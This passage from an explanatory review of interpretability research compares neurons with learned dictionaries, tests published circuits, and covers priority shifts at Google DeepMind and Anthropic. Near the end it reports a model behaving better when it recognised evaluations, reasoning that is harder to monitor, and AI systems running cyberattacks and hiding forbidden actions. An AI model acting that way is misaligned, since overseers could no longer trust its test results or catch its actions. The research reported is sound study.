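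With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons also destroyed nearly all of the behaviour, which suggests that the circuit hadn't missed a second mechanism that does the same job. The circuits were about as small as those made from features of SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten. Its linear approximation affected only the choice of neurons, because the final tests used the original model. RelP also worked without matched pairs of sentences, which is useful because most behaviours have no obvious counterpart to compare them with.

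The main tests cover only one published family of SAEs, and subject-verb agreement is a simple task. Better dictionaries might still outperform neurons. But researchers had been comparing their dictionaries with an unfairly weak baseline, and Arora and colleagues point out that the large cross-layer transcoder study did not include a test of its tracing method with neurons in place of transcoder features.

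### Dallas again

Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method found 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a transcoder in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

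They multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

It's encouraging that two methods found similar steps in two different models. However, the researchers already knew which groups to look for, and they chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons in the circuit. Some labels also fit loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un". Such neurons may still do what the label describes when they act together, but then the meaningful unit is the group rather than the single neuron.

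The edges are a bigger problem. Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for the subject-verb tasks and removed the weakest connections between them. Their best method still needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram. They acknowledge that even the neurons in a reasonably complete circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily. The edges also pass through the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition even if the neurons are free of it.

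### Defining a neuron's role by its circuits

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) look more closely at what single neurons do in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons in this mixture-of-experts model belong to small MLPs called experts. At each layer, a router sends each token to a few of the experts, and another, the shared expert, processes every token.

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given input and which later neurons use its output. Together these form a subcircuit, and the researchers group the neuron's subcircuits into what they call modes. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate the neuron has to judge whether those texts have anything in common, but the researchers treat that question as secondary.

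The neuron that responds to cats and cars shows what difference this makes. Here are two invented accounts of it:

| | Earlier neurons that drive it | Later neurons that use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Two modes** | | |
| on a cat | whiskers, fur | pets |
| on a car | wheels, windows | traffic |
| **One mode** | | |
| on a cat | slanted lines | pointed shapes |
| on a car | slanted lines | pointed shapes |

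The photographs are the same in both accounts, so we can tell only from the circuit whether the neuron has one role or two. Judging the neuron by its circuit is close to using the strict definition of a feature, which requires both a characteristic trigger and a characteristic effect. It also avoids a weakness of dictionaries trained on a single layer, which can't take account of how later layers use their features.

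Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that has a rare mode for tornadoes.

The number of modes presumably depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same. If a neuron has two modes, naming the neuron isn't enough to identify a node, so a circuit diagram would also have to show which mode is active on the given input. Dreyer's PURE went further in vision networks and split such neurons into separate units, so the parts are no longer quite the network's original neurons.

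### How many activations can the model do without?

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons active in the experts the router chose in each layer. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The 2.9% rise may matter, because small differences in loss can represent a lot of training. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of less than 5% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training compute. The figures for Qwen could be quite different, but the weak activations clearly do something together, and an explanation that ignores them will be incomplete.

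The neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The descriptions are also most accurate at these extremes, just as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 were easiest to interpret when they fired strongly.

### Testing the descriptions

AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and then wrote a description of it. Another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

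Random text makes this a fairly easy test. A vague description such as "American places" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from a recipe, but not from a passage about Utah. Even an accurate description can pick out mostly wrong passages when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the description gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires strongly. Among 1,000 ordinary passages, the description would probably pick out the right one, but also about 50 wrong ones.

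A harder test used the description to predict how strongly the neuron activates at every token. The researchers removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the predicted activations in its place. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the procedure could possibly undo. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible predictions could undo 0.08 of that, the predicted activations would undo about 0.06. This is better evidence than the first test because the description has to be right about both when the neuron fires and how strongly, and its mistakes count in proportion to the harm they do.

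The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be hard to do with a completely wrong description. But text written to maximize an activation might mislead in the same way as the optimized images that Cammarata now distrusts.

### Ninety per cent of what?

In a preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He puts the share with two related jobs at about 7%, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

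Counting by pole matters because a neuron can have a different role at each pole. Later parts of the network can distinguish the two roles by sign, so this is less of a problem than responding to cats and cars at the same pole. But both roles use the same outgoing weights, so the negative pole suppresses whatever the positive pole promotes. Bushnaq and colleagues found this inconvenient enough in their decomposition that they added a penalty to split up such cases.

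The percentages also depend on the activation threshold. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so it appears specific to the ship only when the threshold is high. He adds that the result depends on the layer and on whether, for example, closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing.

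His tools also made some neurons look more mixed than they are. They assigned the *Titanic* neuron some unrelated roles, but it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tools missed this because they looked only at the preceding text. In the sets he examined more carefully, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered, though he notes that the samples were small.

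Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he kept one in the essay because early readers felt lost without it. The change from 1.7% to 90% is not a measure of progress, because the two numbers come from different models and different tests. The earlier test measured how well a description could predict activations, while the later one counted how many jobs a neuron has. The models may also have become cleaner. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons and mixtures of experts favour sparse activity, but we would have to run the same tests on old and new models to find out how much of the difference this explains.

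### Larger models need more neurons

The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

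| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are compatible with the circuits of 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues measured the difference between two forms of a verb, so anything that affects both forms equally cancels out. The 286,000 neurons have to support everything the model predicts at that point, including the topic, the style and the grammar. A small circuit is realistic for a narrow question, but a full account of even one token takes far more neurons.

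The comparison may also be slightly unfair to large models. They usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. If a small model has a loss of 3.5 and a large one 2.5, the small one is allowed a rise of 0.10 and the large one only 0.07. This difference could explain some of the increase, though probably not a factor of twenty.

Needing many neurons doesn't make any of them hard to interpret. The study's title refers to cleanness "with respect to the sparsity definition", which is different from Cammarata's claim about jobs. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure separately.

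The same study gives a more direct reason to doubt that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. If the router sent only computer code to a certain expert, a neuron there that responds to any line break would look like a detector of line breaks in code, because it would never receive any others. To check for this, the study replaced the router's grouping of tokens in two models with one from k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. The neurons then looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The study didn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

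inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in that model. The figure of 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had kept intact. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer would reduce this to 12%.

### The response to Cammarata's essay

Some readers were extremely enthusiastic. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to MIT Technology Review's October 2026 article *"We were looking at it wrong"* (summarized in *Media Monitor*, 2026). The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing whether to acquire or partner with Goodfire.

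Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) presents Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as disputing the essay, but according to *Media Monitor*'s summary, he called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability.

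Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. An accurate description of every neuron would not explain how 286,000 of them combine to produce a word. Cammarata replied that some people have taken his claims too far and that he isn't offering a full solution. He also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, which is close to the main point in dispute. If most of the computation depends on combinations, researchers would still need something like a dictionary to find those combinations, however clear the individual neurons are.

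In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs. The post also notes that one of the original reasons for studying circuits was to explain harmful behaviour in situations that nobody anticipated. A small rise in average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about such situations. A mode that is rare in the test data, or an activation that is usually weak, might be important in the cases that matter for safety.

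### Training networks with mostly zero weights

Tigges and colleagues study networks as they are, but researchers can also train a network so that its neurons form simpler circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

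This addresses the problem of 100,000 edges. It should also make the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons, since each additional neuron would need some of the few available connections.

Gao and colleagues then chose simple tasks and removed as many parts of each model as possible while keeping its performance on the task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

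Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and used long lists to make the model close too few brackets. Predicting a mistake is a much harder test of a circuit than explaining correct answers.

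At a given size, however, a model with fewer nonzero weights makes worse predictions. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are designed for matrices full of nonzero numbers. Larger models offer a better tradeoff between ability and circuit simplicity, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits make it unlikely that anyone will build a leading language model this way soon.

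They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In early experiments, changing a clearly understood part of the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model had the expected effect there. But the maps are only approximate, so this method reintroduces the reconstruction error that using plain neurons avoids.

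## How well do discovered circuits hold up under test?

Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict a mistake that the model then made. Researchers have tested few circuits this way, and more often judge them by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when they switch off the rest of the network, complete if it includes everything that matters to the behaviour, and minimal if every part contributes to the behaviour.

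### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this at the end of the sentence to steer attention away from "John", and another group copies the remaining name. The paper gave one of the first nearly complete accounts of a behaviour in a language model.

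Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour as the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, note that Wang's group reported a faithfulness score of 0.2, where 0 would be a perfect match with the full model. Shi and colleagues add that it's hard to know whether 0.2 is good without something to compare it with.

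Completeness is harder to measure because networks can have backups. Wang and colleagues found heads that copy the name mainly when the usual ones are missing. Suppose head A normally copies the name, head B takes over if A is gone, and the score is 4 if either of them works:

| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with A | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
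| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose head A performs a task and head B takes over only when A is removed. A circuit containing only A looks complete as long as no heads are removed. To test completeness, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compare their scores. Removing A reveals that the circuit lacks B, because the model can still perform the task and the circuit can't. Tests of minimality, which check whether the circuit includes unnecessary heads, must also account for backups, since removing B changes nothing while A is present. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove, so checking them all is impractical.

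### What goes in place of a missing part?

A circuit's score also depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s + h − 5), where s comes from the circuit and h comes from an attention head outside it. The head outputs 5 on every prompt, so when s is 3, the neuron's activation is 3. Replacing h with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero gives ReLU(−2) = 0. The circuit then seems to fail, even though the head carries no information about the prompt.

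Replacement activations can also come from a similar prompt. GPT-2 Small should complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Shi and colleagues describe replacing the activations from this prompt with those the model produces when 1973 is changed to 1901. This removes the information about 73 and keeps what the two prompts have in common.

On the year task and the indirect-object task, replacing every activation in the model with those from a different prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This didn't happen when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead. For example, suppose the full model favours the right name by 4. Replacing everything gives the model's answer to the different prompt, which might favour neither name, so the score changes by 4. Replacing only the circuit leaves the other parts in place, and they could still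 push against the right name and lower the score to −1, a change of 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to evaluate it.

### Six published circuits

Shi and colleagues turned the three criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from programs that a compiler had converted into transformer weights, so their true mechanisms were known. Researchers had found the other four by hand: the indirect-object circuit, the year circuit, an induction circuit, and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

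The faithfulness test compared each circuit with the full model on many prompts. If the two are equally good, each should do better on about half of the prompts, and the test accepted any share from 40% to 60%. The completeness test removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's scores still varied with the full model's. If they do, something relevant remains outside the circuit.

To test minimality, or whether every edge in a circuit is needed, researchers first measured how much removing an irrelevant edge changes the score. They added a random path to the circuit, removed an edge from that path, and repeated this thousands of times. An edge that belongs in the circuit should matter more than at least 90% of these random edges.

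The compiled circuits behaved as expected, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. Of the two circuits discovered in small experimental transformers, the induction circuit passed the tests for completeness and minimality, and the Python circuit passed only the minimality test. The two circuits discovered in GPT-2 Small failed all three tests. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and about half of those in the year circuit could be removed with little effect.

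Even a pass is somewhat weak evidence for a circuit. A circuit passes the tests for faithfulness and completeness if the data give no strong reason to reject it, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often a bad circuit would pass.

These tests are very strict, so a circuit that fails them can still have value. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. A random circuit that large can still do badly if it lacks a few essential edges, so the indirect-object circuit clearly includes edges that matter.

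### Does a task have one circuit?

A circuit could meet all three criteria and still reveal little about how the model performs a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose that a circuit should also be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

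One study tested five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the right answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the example circuits.

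One measure of consistency is how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covers, averaged over the examples. Suppose three examples give the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of them, which are A and B. It covers two-thirds of each of the first two circuits and one-third of the last, an average of 56%.

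Specificity was measured by setting a task's circuit to zero and recording the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples, then doing the same with the circuits for the other five tasks. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the specificity gap is 5 points.

They estimated each part's effect with two methods. One was RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used for neurons. The other, EAP-IG, averages gradients over several points between two inputs, much as Marks and colleagues did. Here are the median consistency and the average specificity gap:

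| Parts | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons are far more specific to their task, but their neurons hardly recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. For whole components, the accuracy losses from the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97.

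Simple arithmetic explains part of the result for components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, so a circuit of this size includes most of the model's MLP blocks, whatever the task. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text.

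When Li and Subramani removed only the components unique to one task's circuit, they usually damaged other tasks at least as much as that task, so the task-specific information isn't simply located in those components either. Addition was the exception, because removing the components unique to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. When two methods were applied to the same task, only 23% of the components in either circuit appeared in both, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56% of their components. Someone comparing published circuits could therefore easily mistake a difference between methods for one between tasks.

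### Why the neurons don't recur

The model may solve different examples in the same way despite the low consistency of neurons. The model with the fewest neurons has about 229,000, and each example's circuit contains about 23,000 of them. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Even at 1% of the neurons, the smallest size Li and Subramani tried, a circuit would contain about 2,300. Many of the neurons in circuits this large probably have little effect on the answer, and there is no reason to expect them to recur across examples.

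Removing the neurons that do recur (roughly 900 per task, at 4% of 23,000) usually did far more damage than removing a random set of the same size. One exception was the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This makes sense if attention heads perform most of the computation for that task, as Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small.

We'd also expect a good explanation to vary somewhat between inputs. Adding 36 and 59 should involve features for numbers ending in 6 and 9, but adding 12 and 30 shouldn't. A fixed list of neurons that covers both cases must include some that are idle in one of them. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might redefine a circuit as a fuzzy group of parts whose membership varies with the input.

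Li and Subramani tested SAE features only in Gemma 2 2B, using one family of SAEs. The features were about as specific as neurons, with an average gap of 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. They were slightly more consistent than neurons but much less consistent than components. This limited evidence gives no sign that learned features are a good compromise between components and neurons.

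A model that reuses the same components for many tasks may generalize better, so overlap between tasks isn't always a fault. But Li and Subramani warn against treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm, since addition and science questions also share many components. They tested only small models on tasks with short answers, so larger models on longer tasks might behave differently.

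### Two ways to compute XOR

Even if a circuit passes every test, another circuit may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) use the statistical term "identifiable" for an explanation that is the only one to meet the chosen standard. They trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

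An even smaller invented network shows what can go wrong. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and four neurons:

u = ReLU(a − b), v = ReLU(b − a), s = ReLU(a + b), t = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is u + v + s − 2t, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes".

| a, b | u | v | s | t | u + v | s − 2t | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
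| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When s and t are set to zero, the circuit {u, v} gives the right answer on every input by detecting "a without b" and "b without a". When u and v are set to zero instead, the circuit {s, t} also gives the right answer, by detecting "at least one" and "not both". Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but they use different neurons and different algorithms.

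Researchers can also interpret a single circuit in more than one way. In the circuit {s, t}, neuron s can have the value 0, 1 or 2. If both 1 and 2 count as "true", s computes "a or b", and t rules out the case where both are present. If only 1 counts as "true", s computes XOR itself, and the output repeats it. Both interpretations work equally well on ordinary inputs.

An intervention can test whether s represents XOR or "a or b". When the circuit {s, t} runs on (1, 1) but s takes its value from (1, 0), the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which means "no". If s represented XOR, the swap should have changed the answer to "yes". "No" is correct if s represents "a or b", because at least one input is present in both cases and the swap changes nothing. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and the interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which a network and an algorithm agree.

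Interventions didn't identify a single explanation for the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. They found several algorithms that matched the same network with perfect interchange accuracy, and several places in the network where the same algorithm fit perfectly. Many different circuits also reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. These were tiny networks trained on toy tasks, but larger networks have far more possible circuits, too many for anyone to check them all.

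### When the map does the computing

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers need a map that turns the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. According to the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if, under some such map, interventions on the two have matching effects. Most researchers use linear maps, in line with the idea that features are directions. But the definition allows any map, and it becomes almost meaningless as a result, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough map can match any network to any algorithm.

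The reason is that the map can do the computation itself. Suppose an untrained neuron happens to have these activations:

| a, b | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A map that turns 0.9 and 1.7 into "true" and the other two activations into "false" makes the neuron look like an XOR detector. A different map would make it look like an AND detector. The neuron only needs to give a different activation for each input, so that the input can be identified from the activation. An intervention also requires running the map in reverse, to turn the changed variable back into an activation. This works as long as every possible output has an activation that produces it.

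Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The same approach worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. A perfect score with maps this flexible therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned the algorithm.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The dilemma in the paper's title is about how complex a map researchers should allow. The simplest response is to allow only linear maps, which couldn't produce the XOR detector in the example. But some networks may represent things non-linearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps would miss those representations. If they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

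Researchers could also report how complex a map has to be, instead of just whether one exists. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect score on the indirect-object task became simpler as training went on. This suggests that training brings the network closer to the algorithm, and it lets researchers compare the trained network with the same network before training.

Testing more ablations also helps. Bushnaq and colleagues require a parameter decomposition to work when they remove any combination of the unneeded pieces, and the same rule narrows the choice in the XOR network. The circuit {u, v} fails because adding back s but not t gives the wrong output, 2, on (1, 1). The circuit {s, t} gives the right answer whether u, v, both or neither are added back. The rule doesn't leave a unique explanation, because {u, v, t} also passes, and removing any of its three neurons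 would make it fail. A preference for fewer parts would favour {s, t}.

Shi and colleagues included the compiled programs because their mechanisms are known, which makes it possible to check whether a test rejects the true circuit or accepts a wrong one. But compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so doing well on them is only a minimum requirement for a test.

Researchers could also accept that there may be several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation that isn't unique can still be useful if it lets people predict or control what the network does. The circuits {u, v} and {s, t} both predict the right answers, but they give different predictions for what happens when someone damages neuron t, so anyone who wants to edit the network needs to know which one to trust.

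### Google DeepMind's change of plan

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say they now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

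Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviours that had become important, which involve large models acting as agents and reasoning at length.

They use their own work on SAEs as an example. In 2024 they spent much of their time improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given sparsity, but they didn't know how much accuracy would be enough or what it would let them do. They learned more from practical tests. For instance, they expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider SAEs good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefer simpler methods when researchers already know what they want to study.

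In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got this useful evidence about the model without a circuit, and SAEs did no better than this simpler method.

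Nanda and colleagues don't call reverse-engineering useless, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. They disagree among themselves about how much basic science to do. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another, who had criticized the field for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. Nanda has gone further than the post. Summarizing an interview with him, Wiblin writes that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

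### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on SAEs and attribution graphs, described a similar shift a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully through their parts and the interactions between them. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it is also looking for ways to describe a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

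One practical reason Lindsey gives for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that inspect activations directly could catch some of what the text leaves out.

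Another reason is that AI systems have already done harmful things, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Someone has to find out why, and what happened inside the model when it acted is a natural question for interpretability researchers. A partial explanation can be enough for this, while a complete circuit that takes months to find might come too late. These reasons concern which work is most urgent and aren't evidence that full reverse-engineering is impossible.

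Cammarata is much more optimistic about the original project. He thinks researchers can now go back to studying neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run experiments on a large scale. Agents could test many more circuits than people can. But clear neurons alone wouldn't solve the problems that Li and Subramani found, because a circuit made entirely of accurately labeled neurons can still change from one example to the next.
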